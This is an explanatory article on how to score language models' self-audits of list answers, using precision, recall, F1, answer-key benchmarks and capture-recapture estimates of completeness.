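# Can language models audit their own earlier answers and judge whether a list is complete?

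## What a self-audit is and how its results are scored

A self-audit is a report by a language model (a program that predicts how a text continues) on the errors or omissions in an answer it gave earlier. People often ask a model for a complete list, such as every drug that interacts with a given medicine or all the statutes that bear on a dispute. The list usually gives little sign of how much is missing, and the user then asks the model what it left out. Some users give the list to a newer version of the model and ask the same question.

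When asked to check a list it gave earlier, a model typically adds a few names and perhaps withdraws one. It is hard to tell by looking whether these changes improved the list, since a user who could easily judge the new names would probably not have needed to ask. We have to measure the effect, and before that we need to understand what information the model can use when it reviews its answer.

### What the model can see of its earlier answer

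A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. A list comes about in the same way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, write the probability of a whole list as a product:

p(list) = p(stop | request, all items so far) × the product, over the items, of p(item | request, items before it)

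No term in this product compares the finished list with the items that should be on it. The list ends when stopping becomes a likely enough continuation, which can happen after 14 of 20 items. This is one reason listing is harder for models than judging candidates one by one.

When a model audits its earlier answers, it continues the same text that contains them. *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) formally describes each round of correction as the model taking all the earlier prompts and answers as input and producing a new answer. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, describes each request as "independent and stateless", so the earlier turns must be sent with the new question. According to *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, each answer also becomes part of the input for the next turn.

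Many current models write hidden reasoning before the visible answer, and this reasoning may mention candidates that the model considered and dropped. Whether the model can see it during a later audit depends on the provider and the model. The example conversation in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* keeps the visible text from earlier turns and discards the reasoning, although OpenAI now lets some models receive earlier reasoning. Anthropic keeps the reasoning by default on Claude Opus 4.5, later Opus models and several other recent models, and removes it on older ones. When the reasoning is kept, the model has more to consult during the audit, but the reasoning includes only the candidates that the model wrote down.

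In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can hold a choice that it hasn't written down. They asked 17 models from 2024 and early 2025 to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without stating it. In separate runs, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model had settled on a number beforehand, its rates of "yes" over the ten questions would add up to 1. For eleven models the total was less than 0.05, because they almost always answered "no". Three models had totals near 1, but this may be luck. For one of them, a version of GPT-4o, the total fell from 2.18 to 0 as the range grew from 3 numbers to 30.

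Making a model larger does not solve the problem, if the proof by Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* is right. When a model hosts the word-guessing game Hangman, two secret words may both fit the conversation so far but require different replies to the next guess. A model that sees only the conversation has the same reply probabilities in both cases, so it cannot be reliably right in both. The same argument applies to lists. Suppose that in one run the model considered a certain bridge in its hidden reasoning and rejected it, and that in another run the bridge never came up. If the reasoning is gone and the visible lists are identical, each possible reply to "did you consider that bridge?" has the same probability in both runs. The model's explanation of why it left something out is then a reconstruction. Baldelli and colleagues add that an agent that keeps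 all its hidden reasoning can in principle solve the task, though its input grows very fast.

However, there is some evidence that models can use their earlier internal states when judging their own answers. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted "bread", a word Claude Opus 4.1 had not chosen, into the model's answer and then asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. Lindsey then altered the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text) at a point before the inserted word, so that they represented bread, and the model accepted the word as its own. It was apparently drawing on its earlier internal state and not just on the words, though this doesn't show that it keeps a record of the candidates it rejected. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable", and in a related test the best models detected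 an implanted concept about 20% of the time.

Lindsey also distinguishes introspection from the inferences a model draws by reading its own output, and most self-audits are probably the latter. The model checks its list much as another reader would, using what it knows about the subject. This can work well, since an editor can find faults in a text without having written it. But the model has no privileged view of the gaps, so the audit has to be judged by what it finds.

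### Scoring a list before and after the audit

Suppose exactly 20 bridges cross a river within a city's limits, and a user asks a model to list them all. Those 20 bridges are the answer set, meaning all the items that belong on the list. To score the model, a tester needs a record of the answer set, called the answer key. An answer key can be incomplete, but the one in this example lists exactly those 20 bridges.

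The model lists 14 bridges. Twelve of them cross the river and two cross a canal nearby. The canal bridges are over-inclusions, items on the list that do not belong there. The eight river bridges that the model left out are omissions. Two ratios describe the result:

- Precision is the share of listed items that belong: 12/14 = 0.857.
- Recall is the share of the answer set that the model listed: 12/20 = 0.60.

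A user who sees only the list can estimate its precision by checking the entries, but can't estimate its recall without some knowledge of the other eight bridges. A list with a precision of 0.857 looks fairly good to that user.

F1 combines the two ratios as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.706

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value. If a list named only one bridge and it was correct, precision would be 1 and recall 0.05. The ordinary average of these is 0.525, whereas F1 is 0.095. Chen and colleagues also give an equivalent formula that is easier to use with counts, in which F1 is twice the number of correct items divided by the sum of the list's length and the answer set's size. For the first list, this gives 24/34.

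The user then asks what the model missed. The model withdraws both canal bridges and adds five names, two that it had missed and three that are wrong.

| | Items listed | Correct | Over-inclusions | Omissions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 14 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 0.857 | 0.60 | 0.706 |
| After the removals alone | 12 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 1.000 | 0.60 | 0.750 |
| After removals and additions | 17 | 14 | 3 | 6 | 0.824 | 0.70 | 0.757 |

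The audit raised the list's F1, but it found only 2 of the 8 omissions, and the final list has more wrong entries than the first. As the middle row shows, removing the canal bridges raised F1 by 0.044. The five additions together raised it by another 0.007.

The additions raised F1 even though three of the five were wrong, because a batch of additions raises F1 whenever the share of correct items in it exceeds half the current F1. F1 was 0.75 after the removals, so the share had to exceed 0.375, and two correct items out of five gave 0.4. An audit can therefore raise F1 even when most of its suggestions are false. This may be acceptable for a user who will check every name, but not for one who will act on the list as it stands, such as a list of drug interactions. Any report of the result therefore needs to give precision and recall alongside F1.

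### Planted errors and clean controls

The bridge example scores one audit of one list. To measure how well a model audits in general, testers need many answers with known faults, so they take good answers and insert planted errors, which are mistakes or omissions introduced on purpose. For example, a tester could take the full list of 20 bridges and delete two, or add two canal bridges. Chen and colleagues did this with 240 word lists, such as the set of words that share a given meaning. They asked the model to repair each list by naming entries to remove and entries to add. A planted extra entry counted as caught only if the model named it for removal, and a deleted entry counted as recovered only if the model named it as an addition.

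The detection rate, the share of planted errors that the auditor finds, means little alone because an auditor that objects to everything will find every planted over-inclusion. So testers mix in clean controls, which are answers without planted errors, and count the false alarms, where the auditor reports a fault that doesn't exist. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), one automatic checker flagged 98.7% of the clean clinical notes.

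Subtracting one rate from the other gives net detection:

net detection = detection rate on planted errors − false-alarm rate on clean controls

Net detection, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, runs from −1 to 1. At zero, the auditor flags sound answers as often as it finds planted errors in damaged ones. When Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 review word lists defined by simple spelling rules, its detection rate for planted omissions was 63.6%, but it also proposed additions to 54.4% of the complete lists. Its net detection was therefore 0.092, with a 95% interval that includes zero. This measure is somewhat harsh on omissions, because the auditor must name the missing word to score a detection, while any addition to a complete list counts as a false alarm. A net detection near zero is therefore weak evidence that the auditor was guessing, but good evidence that its additions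 need checking.

Studies define "false-alarm rate" differently. The formula above uses the share of clean answers on which the auditor reports a fault. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests models as reviewers of scientific papers, a panel judges the flags raised on clean papers, and the false-positive rate is the share judged clearly false. The two rates can move in opposite directions. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5's false flags on the machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so its false-positive rate rose from about 9% to 13%.

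How far a user can trust an alarm depends on how common real errors are, so a good net detection score is not enough to judge it. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of calculations in medical physics, one check caught 37% of the planted errors and flagged 5% of the correct results, a net detection of 0.32. Half of the test cases contained an error. If only 1% did, the same rates would produce about 4 true alarms and 50 false ones in every 1,000 cases, and roughly 7% of the alarms would be real. False alarms can outnumber real ones in the same way when a model checks single entries on a mostly correct list. This is often less of a problem for omissions, since long lists from a model are seldom complete.

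### Four questions in one

The question "What did you miss?" combines four questions that need different tests: whether the list is complete, whether the model can detect when the list is incomplete, whether it can name what is missing, and whether it can repair the list without making it worse.

A list's completeness depends on what it contains, not on what the model reports about it. The bridge list's recall rose from 0.60 to 0.70 after the audit, but six bridges would still be missing even if the model had reported that the second version was final.

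A test of whether a model can recognize an incomplete list must also include complete lists, because a model that always replies "there may be others" will be right about every incomplete list even if it can't tell the two apart. A correct reply also may not reflect self-knowledge. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) argues that tests in which models estimate their own correctness often mix up self-knowledge with knowledge of the subject. For example, a model that remembers that the city has 20 bridges can count its 14 entries and conclude that some are missing. It can do this using only a fact about the city, without learning how it came to leave bridges out.

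The count also doesn't supply any names. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by imagining a reviewer who judges perfectly any candidate it can name, but who can name only some of the candidates that are not on the list and does not know how many items there should be. This reviewer can catch every over-inclusion, because the wrong entry is on the page and one query exposes it. It may miss an omission, though. Suppose two cities' bridges agree on every name the reviewer thinks to ask about, but one city has an additional bridge. The reviewer gets the same answers in both cities and cannot tell which it is in. The argument applies to human reviewers too. Chen and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify under these conditions that nothing is missing, but that a reviewer may still notice some omissions. The bridge audit found 2 of the 8 omissions.

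A model can be right that a list is missing something and still fail to repair it, because it may add wrong names when it tries to fill the gap. An audit that only removes wrong entries avoids this problem, but it can't improve recall, however often the user repeats it. In the bridge example, the removals were safe but only two of the five additions were right, so the user would have done best to accept the removals and look up each addition.

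## Scoring a list against a known answer key

The bridge example came with a perfect answer key, which testers rarely have. They first have to decide exactly what the request covers and find every item that belongs on the list. Then they have to match the model's entries to those in the key and choose how to score the list. A mistake at any of these steps can look like a mistake by the model.

### Fixing the request and building the key

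A request for "the bridges over the river" is too vague to score because it doesn't specify whether to count footbridges, a railway bridge that closed years ago, or a bridge that opened last month. A model could give a reasonable list that differs from the key on these points, and the tester would count the differences as errors.

Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) compiled 200 much more specific requests in *WideSearch*. A model answers each one by searching the web and filling in a table. One request is for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from 1 January 2010 to 1 May 2025, with one row per show and columns for the date, tour name, country, city and venue. The answer key has 533 rows, and later concerts don't make it out of date because the request has an end date.

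*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a set of 900 research questions, often names the source to use as well. One question asks for all countries with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. It specifies World Bank data for 2023 and excludes countries with no immunization figure for that year. Without a named source, a country with a population near 1 million might qualify under one database but not another.

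Gupta and colleagues checked their answer keys by having three reviewers research each question without seeing the writer's answer. When a reviewer and the writer disagreed, the team decided whether the key was wrong, the reviewer was wrong or the question was ambiguous. They dropped the ambiguous questions.

The WideSearch answer keys went through several rounds of searching and cross-checking by different people. One person's careful search is often not enough. Wong and colleagues asked ten people to complete two WideSearch tables each, using any tools they liked and taking as long as they needed to feel confident that the answer was complete. Only 4 of the 20 tables matched the key exactly. If these people had written the keys, most would have contained at least one error.

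Building answer keys automatically is cheaper. For *WIDESEEK-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) needed 20,000 tasks to train a small model to fill in such tables. They had Gemini 3 Pro answer each request twice and discarded the request if fewer than 90% of the cells agreed. This removes many requests with unstable answers, but it can't detect items that both answers leave out, so the resulting keys are a poor basis for measuring omissions, though they may be good enough for training.

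### Matching the list to the key

A simple text comparison would treat "St Mary's Bridge" and "Saint Mary Bridge" as different bridges, so it could miss a correct answer. Duplicates can inflate recall. Suppose two of the 12 correct entries on the first bridge list are different names for the same bridge. The list then has 13 distinct entries, of which 11 are correct, so its precision is 0.846 and its recall is 0.55. A scorer that counts both names as hits would report a recall of 0.60. The tester should therefore merge duplicates before counting.

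Gupta and colleagues use a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to match names. It receives the question, the key and the answer. It marks each item in the key as present in the answer or missing (an omission), then lists any entries in the answer that are not in the key (over-inclusions).

Tables take more steps to score. For each WideSearch table, Wong and colleagues chose one or more columns that identify a row, such as the date of a concert. A model first changes variant names in those columns to match the answer key's wording, and a program then pairs rows in the answer with rows in the key. An unpaired row in the key is an omission, and an unpaired row in the answer is an over-inclusion. The program compares paired rows cell by cell, with a rule for each column. Some columns require identical text, others allow small numerical differences or different date formats, and a model judges columns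 where the wording can vary, such as the concert venue.

Wong and colleagues compared this automatic grading with human grading on 200 answers, and the two agreed about 98% of the time. This is good enough for an average over many cells but less reassuring for a verdict on a whole table. At a 2% disagreement rate, a table of 1,000 cells would have about 20 disputed cells, and one wrong judgment is enough to fail a perfect table.

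### All-or-nothing scores and F1

The strictest score is the share of lists that match the key exactly, while F1 gives partial credit. Suppose two models each answer ten requests, and each request has 20 correct items. One model returns six perfect lists and four with nothing right. The other leaves one item off every list but makes no other mistakes. The first model has the higher exact-match score, 60% to 0%, but the second has the higher average F1, about 0.97 to 0.60.

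| | Lists fully correct | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Six perfect lists, four failures | 60% | 0.600 |
| One omission on every list | 0% | 0.974 |

The second model is better for someone who wants a good starting point. Someone who needs complete lists may prefer the first, but only if they can tell which six lists to trust.

Longer lists are also less likely to pass an all-or-nothing score. If each entry is right with probability p, independently of the others, a list of n entries is fully correct with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.999, this is 0.98 for 20 entries but only 0.37 for 1,000. Errors tend to cluster, so real tables should be fully correct somewhat more often than this. But the keys in WideSearch average about 940 cells for the English requests and 2,000 for the Chinese ones, so even a very accurate model will fail most of them.

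Wong and colleagues score tables by F1 over individual cells, F1 over rows, and the share of tables that are fully correct. Some of their results are below, with one from Xu and colleagues. In a team of agents, one copy of the model divides up the request and passes the parts to other copies.

| Who filled in the table | Cell F1 | Row F1 | Tables fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, team of agents | 57.3 | 37.8 | 5.1% |
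| Claude Sonnet 4, team of agents | 62.2 | 38.5 | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, single agent | 41.3 | 20.7 | 0.4% |
| WIDESEEK-R1-4B, team of agents | 40.0 | 15.3 | 0.4% |
| One person (20 requests only) | 82.4 | 69.2 | 20.0% |

The choice of score changes the ranking. OpenAI's o3 completed the most tables without an error, but Claude Sonnet 4 had the higher F1 for both cells and rows. The difference in error-free tables was only about three out of 200. WIDESEEK-R1-4B, the small model that Xu and colleagues trained, nearly matched the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on cells but was over five points behind on rows.

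One wrong detail can spoil a row whose name is correct, so a low row score doesn't necessarily mean that the model missed many items. Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepWideSearch*, also calculate F1 for the identifying column alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working without search tools, scored 45.3 on that column, 32.1 on cells and 15.4 on rows, and completed 0.9% of the tables. The column score is the relevant one for a user who only wants the names. *Ko-WideSearch*, a Korean benchmark from June 2026, found a similar pattern in twenty web agents, which generally found the right set but got details in the rows wrong, with an item F1 of 92.8 and a row F1 of 53.7 in one example.

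Omissions were a large part of the problem in the original WideSearch tests, where recall was well below precision for every group of requests. The ICLR 2026 version of *WideSearch* gives a best success rate of 7%, up from 5.1%. Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so neither figure is a good guide to what current systems can do.

In DeepSearchQA, the answers are much shorter and perfect ones are common. Gupta and colleagues put each answer into one of four categories. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, a system that searches the web over many steps, had the best results in their paper:

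- 66.09% of its answers were fully correct.
- 10.30% contained every correct item but also had extra ones.
- 9.95% contained nothing correct.
- The remaining 13.7% or so had some of the correct items but not all of them.

Its average F1 was 81.90, almost 16 points above the share of fully correct answers. The categories help in planning an audit because they separate answers that only need deletions from answers that need new names. Some extras are hedges on questions with only one answer, such as giving both Brazil and Italy as the winner of the 1994 World Cup.

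The two scores rank other systems differently here too. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort got 59.41% of the answers fully correct and Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 56.56%, but GPT-5 had the lower F1, at 73.24 compared with 76.86. This seems to be mainly because 19.91% of GPT-5's answers had nothing correct in them, compared with 12.78% of Gemini's.

More recent scores are higher. LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* page, which collects published results, lists an F1 of 95.0 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot, the company that makes Kimi, reported this figure itself and did not disclose how it ran the test. An F1 of 95 does not show how many of the lists were complete, since it could come from mostly perfect lists and a few failures or from small mistakes in a large share of the lists.

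### Answers in prose

Many questions have no fixed list of correct items. For example, two answers about which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient can name different dishes and be equally good. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses.

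For each question, GAMUT has a structured description of a good answer. The description can include single facts, strict lists on which every item is necessary, flexible lists from which the answer should name enough items, processes with steps in order, and relationships between things. Each part has one of three levels of importance. Fixed rules then turn the description into about 15 simple checks per question:

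- A strict list becomes one check per item.
- A process becomes one check per step, plus a check that the required steps are in the right order.
- A flexible list of seven dishes becomes one check that the answer names at least two of them, plus a less important check for each dish. A dish outside the seven neither raises nor lowers the score.

A language model then decides whether the answer meets each check, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks in these four groups, the score for one level of importance is:

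score = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

An answer that meets six of ten checks, partly meets two, misses one and contradicts one scores 5/11, or 0.45. If it left out the false statement, the contradiction would become an omission and the score would be 7/10, or 0.70. The formula therefore discourages guessing. The overall score weights the most important level at 60%, the second at 30% and the third at 10%.

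Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score in the paper, 58.7%. That score includes weights and penalties; the share of checks the model met was 55.2%. It missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%, so omissions were about seven times as common as contradictions. Some of the omissions occurred because the model didn't recognize what was in the photograph. Its score rose to 73.7% when Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues rewrote the questions to name the subject.

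Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models and also graded the answers. When Claude Opus 4.8 graded them instead, the ranking was the same and Gemini's score was still 58.7%, so its lead probably doesn't come from its own grading. This comparison can't rule out a bias in the descriptions of good answers, which Gemini drafted. Although people revised them, they may still favor the facts that Gemini tends to find.

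Even with a good key, matching is harder in prose than in a list. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) gives an example in which the key contains the film director Federico Fellini and the answer calls him "Il Maestro", so a search for his name finds nothing. The key also contains Ingmar Bergman. The answer mentions a "Bergman Jr.", a different person, but a search for "Bergman" counts him as a match.

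LongRecall first splits the answer into facts that make sense on their own, replacing pronouns with names. For each fact in the key, it looks for statements in the answer with similar wording and asks a language model whether they establish the fact. If they don't, it looks for statements with a similar meaning and asks again. A fact that fails both times counts as an omission.

Ardestani and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones on 900 pairs of facts from QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists. The F1 scores measure how accurately each method identified true matches, not how complete the answers were.

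| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for the exact name | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Giving a model all the facts in one prompt | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| LongRecall with the same model | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

With the single prompt, almost two thirds of the matches that Gemini 1.5 Flash reported were false. The model often matched a fact in the key to itself instead of finding it in the answer. This method would therefore make the answers look more complete than they were. Newer models may well do better with a single prompt.

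Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, labeled the true matches in this comparison because human labeling at this scale was too expensive. Its labels agreed closely with those of human judges on a small sample. LongRecall did much worse on expert-written paragraphs, with an F1 of 0.53, so recall figures for that kind of text are fairly uncertain.

### When the key has gaps

If the key is incomplete, the scorer counts any correct item the key lacks as an over-inclusion. The first bridge list had 14 entries, of which 12 were correct. Suppose the key contains only 17 of the 20 bridges, and the model named two of the three missing ones. The scorer finds ten matches and reports a precision of 10/14, or 0.714, when the true value is 12/14, or 0.857. As long as everything in the key belongs there, the measured precision is a lower bound on the true precision.

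An incomplete key can make measured recall too low or too high. Here the measured recall is 10/17, or 0.588, which is close to the true value of 0.60. If the model had missed all three of the bridges that the key lacks, it would have been 12/17, or 0.706. Overestimates are probably more common, because an obscure bridge is easy to miss for both the model and the person who built the key.

Gaps are especially harmful when the tester wants to know whether an audit improved a list, since the items that an audit adds are likely to be the less obvious ones. Take the five names that the model added to the bridge list, two of which were correct. Suppose that the key has 18 bridges and lacks exactly those two:

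| | F1 with the full key | F1 with two bridges missing from the key |
|---|---|---|
| Before the additions | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| After the additions | 0.757 | 0.686 |

The additions slightly improved the list, but the tester would conclude that they had made it much worse.

The best remedy for an incomplete answer key is to look up each unmatched item before marking it wrong. If the item belongs on the list, the tester adds it to the key and rescores all the lists. The tester needs to check the unmatched items from every model in a comparison, since otherwise the key will gain correct items from one model's list but not from the others. The key may still lack items that no person or model has named.

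### When only recall counts

Some testers ignore every item that isn't in the key, to avoid wrongly penalizing correct ones. They measure only recall, which adding items can never lower, so a model that responds to "What did you miss?" with 50 random names will score at least as well as before. In the bridge example, a list of all 200 bridges in the region would have a recall of 1, but a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18.

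*DRBench* (2025) tests whether agents can find important facts, which it calls insights, in a company's files, emails and chats as well as on the web. The keys for its 100 tasks contain 1,093 insights in total. Insights that aren't in the key don't count against an agent, because they may still be useful and that's hard to judge automatically. To stop agents from copying out whole files, the grader reads only the first insights in a report, up to five more than the key contains. For an average task, with 11 insights in the key, it reads the first 16.

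The *DRBench* paper acknowledges that the cap is somewhat arbitrary. The cap makes the score depend on order, because a correct insight in seventeenth place doesn't count. It also allows some padding, since a report with 11 correct insights scores the same whether or not it includes five useless ones.

As a partial substitute for precision, *DRBench* also plants irrelevant facts in the files and measures how many of them the agent leaves out of its report. Its basic agent, running on GPT-4o, left out 95.76% of these distractors but found only 13.18% of the insights in the key. An agent can score well on this measure by reporting very little, since even an empty report would leave out every distractor.

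## Estimating how complete a list is without an answer key

Without an answer key, a user can get some idea of how much a list is missing by requesting it several times in separate conversations and counting how often each item appears. The model probably has few items left to add if the lists keep repeating the same ones, and more if each new list has items that the others lack.

Ecologists use the same idea, which they call capture-recapture, to count animals they can't see. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If 40% of the fish in the second catch are marked, the first catch probably took about 40% of the fish in the lake. According to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), people have also used the method to estimate how many faults a large program contains and how many academic articles cover a topic.

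### Two lists

Suppose a user asks twice for the bridges in a larger city. The first list has 30 bridges, the second has 24, and 18 bridges are on both. The first list therefore contains 18 of the 24 bridges on the second, or 75%. If it also contains 75% of all the bridges in the city, the total is 30/0.75, or 40. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the lists and divides by the overlap:

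estimated total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together, the two lists name 36 different bridges, so about four are missing from both. The formula is biased for small samples, but the Chapman estimator, a common correction, gives a similar estimate of 39.8.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to deaths in the Gaza conflict, explains what the two-list estimate assumes. The population must not change between the samples, which is rarely a problem for lists made on the same day, and items must be matched correctly across the lists. If two of the 18 shared bridges had different names on the two lists and the tester missed both matches, the overlap would fall to 16 and the estimate would rise to 45.

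The samples must also be independent, meaning that an item's presence on the first list doesn't affect its chance of being on the second, so the requests need separate conversations. If the user asks "Are there any others?" in the same conversation, the model will mostly avoid repeating itself, so the lists will have almost no overlap and the estimate will be far too high.

The least realistic assumption is that every item has the same chance of appearing, since a model will name famous bridges more often than obscure ones. Suppose a city has 60 bridges. Thirty are famous and each have a 90% chance of appearing on any list, and the other thirty each have a 10% chance. Two lists will have about 30 bridges each and share about 25, nearly all of them famous, so the formula gives a total of about 37. Together the lists name about 35 bridges, so the user would think they were almost complete when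 about 25 were missing.

### Ten lists

More lists help because they show which items are rare. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, explain an estimator called Chao2, which ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area. For m lists, the formula is:

estimated total = S_obs + ((m − 1)/m) × Q1² / (2 × Q2)

S_obs is the number of distinct items across all the lists, Q1 is the number that appear on exactly one list, and Q2 is the number that appear on exactly two. Items that appear on three or more lists count only toward S_obs, because they carry little information about what is missing.

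Suppose ten lists name 40 different bridges, of which 12 appear on one list and 6 appear on two. The estimate is:

40 + 0.9 × 12² / (2 × 6) = 50.8

The pooled list therefore looks about 79% complete.

Chao and Colwell derive the formula from Good-Turing estimation, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. They first estimate how many new items the next list would contain. In the example, 12 bridges appear on only one of the ten lists, so each list has on average 1.2 bridges that the other nine lack. An eleventh list should also have about 1.2 new bridges.

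The next step is to estimate the chance that a new list will include a given missing bridge. A bridge that has appeared on only one list has an average chance of 2 × Q2 / ((m − 1) × Q1) of appearing on another, which is 1 in 9 here. If the missing bridges have the same chance, there must be 1.2 × 9 = 10.8 of them to supply 1.2 new names per list. If their chance is lower, which seems likely, there must be more of them, so Chao2 is a lower bound.

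The Chao2 estimate is close to the true total when the rarest items are about equally likely to appear, however much the common ones differ. In the city with 30 famous and 30 obscure bridges, ten lists would give a Chao2 estimate of about 60, the true total, while two lists would give an estimate of 37.

However, the estimate is imprecise with so few lists. In the ten-list example, Chao and Colwell's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 43 to 81 for the total, so the pooled list could be between 49% and 93% complete. By their formulas for further sampling, about eight more lists should bring the pooled list to 90% of the estimated total, but reaching all of it would take about 50.

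### Why the items need checking first

Suppose the user looks up the 12 bridges that appeared only once and finds that the model invented six of them. The estimate changes a great deal:

| | Different items | On one list | On two lists | Estimated total | Apparent completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 40 | 12 | 6 | 50.8 | 79% |
| After removing six inventions | 34 | 6 | 6 | 36.7 | 93% |

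Invented names made up only 15% of the list, but removing them cut the estimated number of missing bridges from 10.8 to 2.7 because the formula squares Q1. An invented name is likely to appear on only one list, since the model may well invent a different one next time, and each name that appears only once raises the estimate. A spelling variant that the tester fails to merge has the same effect.

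Testers should therefore verify the items and merge duplicates before they estimate anything. If they can't check every name, they should start with those on only one or two lists, because those names determine the estimate of what is missing. Having the model filter its own pooled list takes less work, but it only removes the invented items that the model can recognize.

### Counting the theorems a model could name

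Good-Turing estimation can also use individual names instead of whole lists. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives the basic rule that the chance of the next observation being new is about equal to the share of observations so far that occurred only once. If the ten lists contain 240 names, counting repeats, and 12 of them occur only once, the next name has about a 5% chance of being new. The rule doesn't give the number of missing bridges, because a few fairly rare bridges or hundreds of very rare ones could make up that 5%.

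In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate version to estimate how many theorems and diseases nine models from early 2025 or before could name. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems and 3,000 times for 50 diseases. They kept only theorems found in Wikipedia or either of two mathematical databases, and only diseases listed in the Disease Ontology, a medical catalogue. They also merged different names for the same item.

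They then counted the items that appeared once (n₁), twice (n₂) and so on, and estimated how many new ones would appear if they collected t times as many answers again:

new items = h₁n₁ + h₂n₂ + … + hₖnₖ

hₛ = −(−t)ˢ × P(at least s successes in k trials, each with probability 1/(t + 1))

Without the probability in the second line, the weights for t = 1 would alternate between 1 and −1. For larger t, they would grow so fast that the estimate would be useless. Li and colleagues used t = 100, so each item that appeared three times would add a million to the total. With k = 8, which they used for most of the models, the probability reduces this to about 52. The method is called smoothed Good-Turing estimation because of this damping.

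Li and colleagues also define a seen knowledge ratio, the number of items the model named divided by the estimated total. Some of their results are below.

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Ratio | Diseases named | Estimated total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 0.59 | 589 | 1,096 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 0.82 | 523 | 706 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 0.84 | 1,777 | 7,564 | 0.23 |
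| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 0.38 | 763 | 763 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 0.19 | 298 | 306 | 0.97 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o but had a lower estimated total, because a smaller share of its theorems were rare. Li and colleagues think the estimated ranking is more plausible, since GPT-4o had more training data.

They tested the method by hiding half, two thirds or three quarters of the answers and predicting how many theorems appeared only in the hidden part. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part, whereas the totals in the table assume 100 times as many further answers as were collected. The tests therefore support short-range predictions, such as how many new items a few more lists would add, much better than they support the totals.

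The totals also depend on the prompt and the model's settings. They rose when the prompt gave clearer instructions, including a request for rare theorems, and when it asked for 20 theorems instead of 10. They also rose at a higher temperature, which makes the model pick less likely tokens more often. The totals are therefore better understood as what the model would eventually name under a particular prompt and settings, though Li and colleagues describe them as the model's internal knowledge.

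### What repeated lists can't reveal

Qwen2.5 7B had a ratio of 1.00 for diseases even though it named only 763, or about 6% of the 11,872 human diseases in the Disease Ontology. A ratio of 1.00 means only that asking the same question again would probably produce nothing new.

The estimates have this limit because the counts contain no information about items the model never names. If the city with 60 bridges had 20 more that the model never mentioned, the Chao2 estimate would still be about 60. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) explains that lists give no information about what they all miss if they depend on each other in a way that can't be corrected for. A survey, *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), warns against estimating how much a database lacks from samples of the database itself. Estimates from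 one model's repeated lists have the same problem.

Agreement between lists is weak evidence that they are complete. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) measured how much lists agree when the same question is repeated. In July 2026, they sent 200 questions to the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity from Germany and the United States. They asked each question 50 times for every pairing of chatbot and country, which gave 60,000 responses. They compared lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two.

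Two answers from the same system had an average overlap score of 0.60, which is the score for two eight-item lists that share six items. The list was the same every time for only 65 of the 1,200 combinations of question, system and country. Most of the variation was between individual questions, and objective questions had more stable answers than subjective ones. A single system named 105 different items across its answers to one question about board games.

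These figures may not apply to requests for complete lists. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues excluded questions with no clear limit, such as a request for all known minerals, and many of their questions asked for a few examples or recommendations. Two answers to a request for examples or recommendations can differ without either being incomplete. The researchers also didn't check whether the answers were correct.

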